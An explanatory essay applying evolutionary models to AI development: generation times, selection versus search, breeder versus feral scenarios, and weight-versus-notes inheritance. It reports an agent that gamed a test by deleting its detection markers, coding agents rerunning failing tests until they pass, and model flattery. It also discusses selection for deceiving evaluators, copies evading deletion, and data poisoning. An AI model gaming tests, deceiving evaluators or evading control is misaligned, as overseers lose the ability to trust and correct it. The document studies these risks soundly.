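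A designer can make the transmission term large and positive. Suppose the developer finds and fixes the fault that makes the 60-percent candidate fail certain tasks, which adds 15 points to every successor. Selection adds 10 points, and transmission subtracts 5 for luck and adds 15 for the repair, so the average rises by 20 points instead of 5. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines such designed changes with selection by test scores. Ten generations of such a system therefore involve a very different amount of evolution from ten generations of yeast.

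### Selection, inherited learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare these sources of change in their paper on adaptation. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and only one action succeeds in each generation. Only the individuals that chose it leave offspring. A lineage whose members all act alike dies out the first time the other action succeeds, so the best lineage divides its members in proportion to each action's chance of success. If action A succeeds 60 percent of the time, 60 percent of the lineage should take it. Lo and Zhao define a lineage's growth regret as the log growth it loses by dividing itself differently.

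In their numerical example, the chance that A succeeds changes permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behavior, while the rest still follow the old one. The table shows the average number of generations before the population's regret falls to 1 percent of its starting level. The last column is calculated from the same figures, on the assumption that a system tests its variants one after another and each test makes a generation 5 percent longer.

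| How the population adapts | Generations | Time, in units of a generation without search |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 | 22 |
| The same, with 1 variant per generation | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| The same, with 5 variants | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| The same, with 20 variants | 3.7 | 7.4 |

Selection alone is slow because the well-adapted lineage starts out very rare. Its advantage over the others is 0.081 per generation, so by the takeover bound it needs about 114 generations to become as common as they are. If it started at one in 100 million, it would need about 114 more. Lo and Zhao prove that this delay grows without limit as the starting share shrinks. Their model has no mutation, so if no one has the right behavior at the start, the population never adapts.

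Inherited learning removes the dependence on the starting share, because the poorly adapted lineage can improve without being replaced by a rare competitor. In each generation, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior (10 percent in the example) and passes the improvement on.

However, learning has to be fast enough. Lo and Zhao prove that learning beats selection in the long run if the fraction exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial advantage per generation. Here the threshold is 7.8 percent. With learning at only 1 percent per generation, the population takes 223 generations, compared with 145 with no learning. Slow learning shrinks the well-adapted lineage's advantage before that lineage has spread. By a rough calculation, the lineage would level off at about 0.6 percent of the population.

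The third mechanism is search, in which an agent produces n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap to the best behavior, up to a maximum that depends on the difficulty of the problem. An outside evaluator picks the closest variant, which then learns as before. In the long run, regret shrinks exponentially, and search adds 2·G to the rate, where G is the average log improvement from the best of the n variants.

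In the most favorable case, a single variant can close almost the whole gap. G is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n for large n, so search adds about 2 log n to the rate. Ten variants add 5.9 and 10,000 add 19.6, so a thousand times as many variants add only a little over three times as much. In the harder problem in the table, a variant can close at most half the gap, and search can add at most 1.4. Even with unlimited variants, the population would still need three generations.

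The last column of the table shows that 20 variants tested in sequence take longer than one. Lo and Zhao calculate that, in sequence, five variants take the least time for this problem. When the tests run in parallel, more variants always help.

The model favors search by assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. But in AIDE2's main run, most rewrites failed. Bad variants and noisy tests would shrink the gain from search, so the ranking of the three mechanisms is more believable than the ratio of 145 generations to four.

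### Progress toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also study what happens when the evaluator rewards the wrong behavior. Search and learning proceed as fast as before, but toward the evaluator's target. The lineage improves steadily by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret never vanishes, and additional variants only bring it to the wrong behavior sooner.

For example, suppose the best behavior is still 60 percent A, but the evaluator rewards 70 percent. Within a handful of generations, the searching lineage settles at a permanent growth loss of 0.023 per generation, more than a quarter of what it lost just after the environment changed. The rare lineage that already had the right behavior will eventually replace it, since selection depends on actual offspring and not on the evaluator's score. But its advantage is only 0.023 per generation, so starting from one in 10,000, it needs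 about 400 generations to become as common.

A smaller error would do less harm per generation but last longer. If the evaluator rewarded 62 percent, the correction would take about 11,000 generations. The correction also depends on some lineage already having the right behavior. If every developer used the same faulty benchmark, the model would contain no better lineage that could take over.

Agents have already exploited faulty tests. Lo and Zhao cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop falsely claiming it had used tools. It achieved a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

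### Descent on a tree of programs

Harris drops the assumption that successors approach a fixed best behavior. In his tree of self-designing programs, a line of descent never returns to an earlier point. He estimates that the number of programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, and that nearly all such programs would crash or run forever. Random changes would almost never produce a working AI, so the kinds of successors each program tends to design matter in his model.

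Fitness, the computing power that humans allocate to a program's descendants, can fall even when humans reward better programs. Suppose every program designs just one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its designer. Humans have no alternative to choose, so fitness falls for as long as the line continues. Changing the allocation rule would not help, because there is no better program to receive the resources.

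Fitness can fail to rise in biology too, for a different reason. If mutations are large compared with the width of a fitness peak, most offspring of the fittest type are less fit than their parent. Harris gives a formula for this effect, which researchers call survival of the flattest. When mutations are as large as the peak is wide, a peak with a maximum fitness of 2 supports long-run growth by a factor of only 1.24 per generation. A lower peak with a maximum of 1.5, but a width ten times the size of the mutations, supports growth by a factor of 1.43, so the population on the lower peak outgrows the other.

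In Harris's model, long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of all of a program's descendants. Suppose one line has a fitness of 1.5 in every generation, while another has 0.5 for ten generations and 2 thereafter. After ten generations, the first line is 59,049 times as large. The second overtakes it in generation 49 if humans keep running such a tiny lineage for that long. In that case, a forecast based on the first ten generations would be wrong about which line ends up larger.

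Harris proves that almost the whole population ends up near the highest fitness any program can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only produces copies of itself. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent, and take the group of locked copies with fitness above 1.9. Once a locked copy with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its line grows by a factor of 1.95 per generation. Everything outside the group grows by a factor of at most 1.9. Even an unlocked program with a fitness of 2 has at least a tenth of its offspring in the group, so it adds at most 1.8 to the rest. The group therefore takes over the population, and the same argument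 works for any threshold closer to 2.

However, the result doesn't limit how long the population takes to approach the maximum. It can't do so until some program has discovered designs near the maximum, which might take ten generations or a million. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, new programs can keep outgrowing all the old locked copies while producing mostly useless successors, so that programs with zero fitness repeatedly make up almost a 1 − η share of the population.

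A weaker condition requires that every program have at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run average growth then stays above η times the maximum. This is a low floor, a tenth of the maximum if η is 10 percent.

Preserving old versions resembles locking, but a locked copy keeps receiving computing power in proportion to its fitness. Companies that retire their models after a year or two don't meet this condition, even if they keep the weights.

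Harris then assumes that fitness is the sum of genuine capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both traits rise to their maximum. He suggests allocating resources by objective performance on computing tasks, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Lo and Zhao's result applies here too, since an objective test can still measure the wrong thing.

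### How Darwinian AI development is

In Harris's model, humans choose which programs to run. Hendrycks, who argued that evolution depends on the number of generations, concludes that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich object that this conclusion relies on using "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks first shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding also meets those conditions, and selfishness is expected only when no one guides the selection.

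Many dog breeds have instead become meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction. By this standard AI systems are still domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other models.

They also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less typically Darwinian. In a typical case, small random variations accumulate and pass from a few parents to their offspring. AI developers make large changes, sometimes redesigning a system from scratch, and they borrow ideas from rivals. A useful method can therefore reach five model families within one generation without any of them replacing the others. They think the designers' foresight matters most, especially when deciding which variants to keep.

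The objection concerns the direction of evolution more than its speed. A breeder can change a species quickly, and a designer can change a model even faster. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI systems for lethality and completely control their reproduction.

Hendrycks could reply that an AI might hide its selfishness if it understands how humans select it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its selfishness still needs an explanation. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

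Harris's result on deception gives part of the missing reason. When human judgment determines fitness, selection rewards any behavior that misleads the judges, even in systems that were not already selfish. But humans in his model cannot change their tests in response to what they see, so it leaves open whether designers would notice the deception in time.

Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim. If AI systems went feral, meaning they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, the result could be very dangerous. Even then, evolution might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their successors by their own criteria.

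### When humans choose the parents

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry's response in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), treats this as much the same as the distinction between domestication and blind evolution. The two sides disagree mainly about how safe the breeder scenario is and how easily it could turn into an ecosystem scenario.

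Current AI development is mostly a breeder scenario, even where much of the process is automatic. Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. But people chose its benchmarks and ran it, so it fits their own definition of a breeder scenario. The system shows that a breeder can automate nearly every step except the choice of criteria.

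More generations do mean faster evolution in a breeder scenario, as long as each generation has its own informative test. Each round then adds a response to selection, as in the maize field, plus whatever the designers contribute. The selection criteria set the direction, so if they are wrong, shorter generations bring a lineage to the wrong target sooner.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the selection criteria will cause trouble. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, such as more milk or wool. AI developers select for intelligence, which could make each generation better at deceiving people and escaping control. The worry is plausible, but it would come true only if control weakened faster than developers strengthened their safeguards. Developers can also select for obedience, and intelligence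 and obedience could increase together.

Müller and colleagues add, in their reply to Boudry, that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of going undetected in 1,000 independent tests. If each new generation has a 1 percent chance of introducing such an undetected fault, the chance that at least one has appeared is 10 percent after ten generations and 63 percent after a hundred. This risk grows with the number of generations even if average behavior hardly changes.

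### When no one chooses the parents

The ecosystem scenario comes closest to the conditions under which Hendrycks's claim about generations would hold. A program that copies itself faster leaves more copies, so copying is itself a round of selection and no developer has to organize a test.

Attempts to stop the copying can also drive selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape. They compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose every program makes 200 copies and operators delete 99 percent of them, leaving two. If operators catch only 98 percent of a variant's copies, four remain. The variant doubles relative to the others in each generation, so if it starts at one in a million, it becomes as common as the rest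 in about 20 generations. If operators deleted every copy of both types, neither would spread.

In this example, shorter generations bring escape sooner because the advantage arises at each round of copying. Twenty one-hour generations take less than a day. But if operators searched for stray copies only once a week, selection for evading them would act weekly, and the copies made between searches would not speed it up.

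Copying also has to produce useful differences. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of variation. Copying errors would rarely supply useful variation, because nearly all random programs fail. An AI that edits its successors could supply better variations, but designing them would take time, so a useful generation would last longer than a copy operation.

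Müller and colleagues argue that the transition to an ecosystem could begin inside a breeder scenario, because systems that deceive people could gain access that lets them copy themselves with inherited differences. They cite cases of systems copying themselves, but these cases don't show that the copies vary, compete and persist.

Rana and Singh propose to check for those further properties by assessing whether a system can create instances by itself, whether its changes persist in descendants, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to outside tools and computing power. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for instructions, memories, adapters and merged models. If the records were dated, a regulator could use them to measure the generation time of each inherited part, but would need a separate test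 for the amount of change per generation.

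## Choosing a generation for a given question

An AI agent's weights, notes and code can all carry inherited traits, and they change at different speeds. A forecaster therefore has to pick one trait and work outward from it, in five steps:

1. Name the trait in a form that someone could test.
2. Find what holds it: the weights, the agent's memory or its code.
3. Find the event that copies the trait to a new holder and can change it on the way.
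4. Measure the parent's average age at that event, which is the generation time, T.
5. State the selection advantage per unit of calendar time, and the period over which someone measured it.

Swapping parts of the agent shows where a trait is stored, which is the second step. If the trait disappears when someone empties the agent's notes, it is stored in the notes. If it persists with empty notes but disappears with a different model, it is stored in the weights. A trait that depends on both requires an evolutionary model with two speeds, which is covered after the simpler cases.

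For the third step, *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) offers a usable rule from the study of culture, which is to count each transmission event as one generation. A generation begins with a birth in biology and with the expression of an idea in culture. For an agent's notes, the corresponding event is another agent taking up a note.

### Flattery in a commercial model

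Suppose the trait is flattery, measured as the share of a user's false claims that a commercial model agrees with. The model agrees just as often in a new session without notes or special instructions, so the trait is in its weights. The copying event is the training of a successor that later has successors of its own. For OpenAI's releases since GPT-5, the interval between these events is 52 to 234 days, depending on which models descend from which.

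Suppose also that the developer's candidate models agree with 20 percent of false claims on average, and that the developer picks one that agrees with 24 percent because test users like it. If half of the 4-point gap carries over to the next generation, the average rises by 2 points per generation. After two years, it would be 48 percent if a generation lasts 52 days (14 generations) and 26 percent if it lasts 234 days (three generations). But if the average grew with the amount of customer feedback in training, at a steady 5 points a year, it would reach 30 percent with either generation length.

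The training data complicate the third step. Gilestro cites work in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behavior in models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest. Two successive releases may therefore have each learned the same disposition from the same web pages. If so, the later release did not inherit it from the earlier one, and the interval that matters is the time between changes to the training data.

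### A habit in shared notes

Suppose some coding agents at a large company keep rerunning a failing test until it happens to pass. The habit survives a change of model but disappears when someone empties the agents' notes. Each project has an instruction file, and a team starting a new project copies the file from an existing one. Here, each copy starts a new generation, and edits made between copies count as learning.

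The company can measure the interval from its source control, which records when teams create and copy files. Suppose the files are 30 days old on average when a team copies them, and files with the habit give rise to 1.2 times as many new files as the others, perhaps because their projects seem to finish sooner. The selection advantage is then 0.18 per generation, or 2.2 per year. If one file has the habit for every hundred that don't, half the files will have it after 25 generations. That is a little over two years, whereas a forecaster who counted hourly edits as generations would predict 25 hours.

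The interval could be much shorter if existing projects also copied from each other. Perreault points out that culture can spread like an epidemic because people learn from their contemporaries as well as their elders. If projects passed the file on after a day instead of a month, with the same advantage per copy, the 25 generations would take 25 days.

Agents may also combine notes from several sources instead of copying one file whole. Suppose the trait is the number of times an agent reruns a test before asking for help, and each new agent averages the habits of two others. Averaging should make the agents more and more alike until selection has nothing left to choose from. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, describe a model that shows why this need not happen. If V is the variance of the trait among the parents and ε is the variance of the errors learners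 make when they observe a parent, the next generation has variance

V′ = (V + ε) / 2.

If V starts at 4 and ε is 1, the variance falls to 2.5, 1.75, then 1.375, and settles at 1, the variance of the errors. Averaging removes variation and copying errors restore it, so agents that averaged without error would all end up with the same habit.

### An ability in a chain of fine-tunes

In Cebrian's data, 65.9 percent of fine-tunes kept their parent's ability to handle images. If every fine-tuning run keeps it at that rate, 43 percent of models still have it after two generations and 29 percent after three. Half of them lose it within about 1.7 generations. In the fastest chains on Hugging Face, where a generation takes a month, that is less than two months. If the typical parent is six months old when it is fine-tuned, it is ten months.

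A model's chance of losing the ability to handle images depends only on the number of fine-tuning runs. Three runs over a weekend remove the ability as often as three runs over a year, so a developer judging whether a downloaded model still has it should count generations and ignore dates. Most fine-tunes on the site are only one generation from their earliest recorded ancestor, so if every original model could handle images, about 60 percent of all fine-tunes would keep the ability.

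In this calculation, the ability declines even if models with it leave as many offspring as models without it. The fifth step should therefore give the rate of loss and set the selection advantage at zero until someone measures it.

A trait that disappears from one chain may survive in another. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models holds an item when each holds it with probability q and their holdings have correlation ρ:

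ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N).

For three fine-tunes that each keep a skill with probability 0.659, the chance that at least one keeps it is 96 percent if they lose skills independently and 81 percent if the correlation is 0.5. Merging with a sibling that kept the skill could then restore it. In Gilestro's simulations, lineages that used their own collapsed output as the standard for later data never recovered what they had lost.

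| | Flattery in a commercial model | Test reruns in shared notes | Image handling in fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the trait | Weights | Agent memory | Weights |
| Copying event | Training a successor that has successors | Starting a project from a copied file | Fine-tuning a downloaded model |
| Interval | 52 to 234 days | 30 days (assumed) | One to six months |
| Change | 2 points per generation (assumed) | Advantage of 2.2 per year (assumed) | 34% lose it per generation |
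| Result | 26 to 48% after two years | As common as its absence after two years | Half lost in two to ten months |

### Genes and culture

Many of an agent's habits depend on both its weights and its notes, and the notes may change hundreds of times before an operator changes the weights. Humans similarly inherit genes and learn from other people. *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) explains why genes and culture can favor different behavior. Parents pass on genes once, at conception, but teach their children for years. People can also teach strangers, so a celibate priest may pass on culture to many people without having children.

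Weights and notes are passed on by different rules, as genes and culture are, so what helps one can hurt the other. Two chromosomes in the same body have no such conflict because they reach offspring by the same rules. An agent receives its weights all at once but collects notes over time from many sources, so a note can spread widely even if it makes the operator less likely to keep the model. *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016) simulates agents with this structure, whose genes stay fixed for life and supply their first cultural information, which then changes with experience.

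Boyd and Richerson find the outcome by holding one inheritance system fixed at a time. For each possible set of genes, they find the culture that would spread best, and these points form the "culture line". For each possible culture, they find the genes that would spread best, which gives the "gene line". Where the lines cross, neither genes nor culture can do better by changing alone. A forecaster could do the same for agents by working out which notes each model would end up with and which model a developer would keep given those notes. The crossing point shows where the model and notes could come to rest, but not when, because the calculation leaves out generation time.

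Tracking changes over time requires an equation for each system. McElreath and Henrich suggest a test for whether the second is necessary. If someone who knew only the genes and the environment could predict behavior in the next period, a single equation is enough. For agents, the test is whether someone who knew the models and the tasks but not the notes could predict next month's behavior.

Models with two equations can still put fast and slow processes on the same timescale. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* criticizes a classic model by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman for implicitly assuming that births, deaths and cultural transmission happen at similar speeds, when transmission is generally much faster. A model of AI that updates both weights and notes once per "generation" also assumes that they change at similar speeds.

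### A worked example with two speeds

Suppose a company's agents run either model A or model B and read notes from a shared pool. Let p be the share of agents running A, and q the share of notes that contain the habit of rerunning tests. Agents running A favor these notes when they copy, and agents running B avoid them. At every step, the log odds of the habit, ln(q/(1 − q)), change by

0.05 · (2p − 1).

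The habit gains 0.05 per step if every agent runs A and loses 0.05 if every agent runs B. Every k steps, the company replaces the weights of some agents. Its managers blame A for the habit, so they reduce the log odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

3 · q.

One replacement cuts the odds of A twentyfold if every note contains the habit, but leaves A's share about the same if hardly any do. The table shows the share of notes with the habit, starting with the habit in 1 percent of notes and A on 90 percent of agents.

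| Step | Weights never replaced | Replaced every 200 steps | Replaced every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| 200 | 97% | 97% | 4% |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 50% | Nearly 0% |
| 600 | Nearly 100% | 0.03% | Nearly 0% |

A forecast that treats the weights as fixed is exact until the first replacement. With replacement every 200 steps, it is badly wrong by step 400. With replacement every 20 steps, it predicts that the habit will reach 97 percent, but the habit peaks at about 30 percent and declines. Both schedules end with A on about 10 percent of agents and the habit almost gone. The replacement interval therefore hardly affects the final state, but it affects how many agents pick up the habit in the meantime.

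The forecaster can treat the weights as fixed if the forecast ends before the next replacement or if the new weights affect the habit just as the old ones did. Otherwise, the forecaster should compare k with the time the notes take to settle. At its initial advantage of 0.04 per step, the habit takes 230 steps to go from 1 to 99 percent. If replacements are much further apart than that, the notes settle each time, so the forecaster can find their resting point for each set of weights and then track only the weights. If replacements are closer together, the forecaster needs both equations.

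Researchers on human evolution often leave either genetic or cultural evolution out of their models. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's The Origin and Evolution of Cultures*, observes that Boyd and Richerson's models do not usually let genes and culture evolve at the same time, although he grants that including everything would make the models less clear. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, calls models that ignore the dynamics of culture "acultural". The argument for such models is that biology constrains culture so strongly that social scientists can reasonably ignore cultural transmission. A developer makes a similar assumption about AI when they test a model with an empty memory and expect agents with months of notes to behave the same way.

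### When the faster process is not fast enough

Assuming the faster process has already settled can also give wrong results. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans' capacity to restore AI systems grows with their population. More capacity favors more alignment, so humans and alignment can grow together. But the AI population grows too, and it harms humans if the aligned share stays below 32 percent. Humans are safe if the share passes 32 percent before the human population begins to fall.

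Lo and Zhao simulated this race twice from the same starting point. With five shocks in the first human generation, the AI population grew slowly, the aligned share passed 32 percent in the fourth human generation, and humans kept growing. With one shock, the AI population grew too quickly and humans declined toward zero. Over 1,000 random sequences of shocks, humans won within ten generations 52 percent of the time.

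The simulation assumes that AI behavior adjusts instantly to whatever selection currently favors. But in Lo and Zhao's simulation of the period after human control, adjustment typically took longer than this whole race, and they acknowledge that such delays may influence the outcome. Their 52 percent figure assumes instant adjustment, and slower adjustment might change who wins.

Notes may also change less over the long run than their daily edits suggest. In *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita (2018) simulated the joint evolution of language and biology. Culture usually changed faster than biology over short periods but slowly over long ones, and they conclude that biological evolution can keep pace with culture. An agent may likewise add and delete the same instruction every week. A two-speed model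 should therefore use the net change in the notes between weight replacements, which may be far smaller than the sum of the edits.

### When notes and weights affect each other

Gene-culture researchers also warn against separating genes and culture when each affects the other. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* notes that what people learn can depend on their genes, and that the spread of a cultural trait can change which genes selection favors. The usual example of culture changing selection is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk as an adult, which spread among people who kept dairy animals. In *Not by Selection Alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) write that many people think the evidence for gene-culture coevolution is limited to a few cases like this one, and argue for a broader definition that also covers chance and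 migration.

In AI, notes can also change the weights directly, when a developer trains the next model on the output of agents that used those notes. Emptying the notes may then no longer remove the habit of rerunning tests. The forecaster has to repeat the second step of the procedure, because the weights now hold the trait and its generation time has changed.

Rapid cultural evolution may also make genetic evolution more difficult, a possibility raised in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (2021). Notes that work around a model's weakness could have this effect if the developer tests only agents with notes, because the developer would not see the weakness and so would not train it away.

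### Five common mistakes

| Mistake | Warning sign | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a rate from one candidate and an interval from another | The advantage and the interval come from studies of different events | Too fast if the interval is the shorter of the two, too slow if it is the longer |
| Counting siblings as successive generations | The count rises when more companies or users join | Too fast |
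| Counting identical copies | No copy differs from its source in anything it can pass on | Too fast |
| Trusting version names | The estimate lists version numbers but no parents | Too slow if there were private intermediate models, too fast if some versions share the same weights |
| Equating AI and human generations | The estimate compares numbers of generations without the change in each | Wrong in either direction |

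Mixing units usually causes the largest errors, but it is also the easiest mistake to catch, because the reader only has to check that both figures refer to the same event.

Errors in comparisons with human generations are harder to catch because the arithmetic may be correct. The number of AI generations in one human generation does not show how much changes in each generation. In Lo and Zhao's comparison of mechanisms, inherited learning alone made a more than sixfold difference. People also change a good deal within one generation by learning from each other, which a count of births leaves out.

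### What to ask of a published estimate

A published estimate should specify the trait, what carries it, the event that counts as a generation, how the author determined the parents, and whether the interval was measured or guessed. It should give the selection advantage per unit of calendar time and the period over which it was measured. If the forecast holds the weights fixed while the notes change, it should include when the weights are next due to be replaced.

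The estimate should also give the shortest and longest plausible intervals and the result for each. In the flattery example, the results range from 26 to 48 percent after two years. Because the whole range is under 50 percent, a reader can accept that flattery will stay below half without knowing which OpenAI models descend from which. The claim that it will stay below 40 percent holds only with the longer intervals, so before relying on it, a reader would need the developer to disclose which earlier model each release came from.
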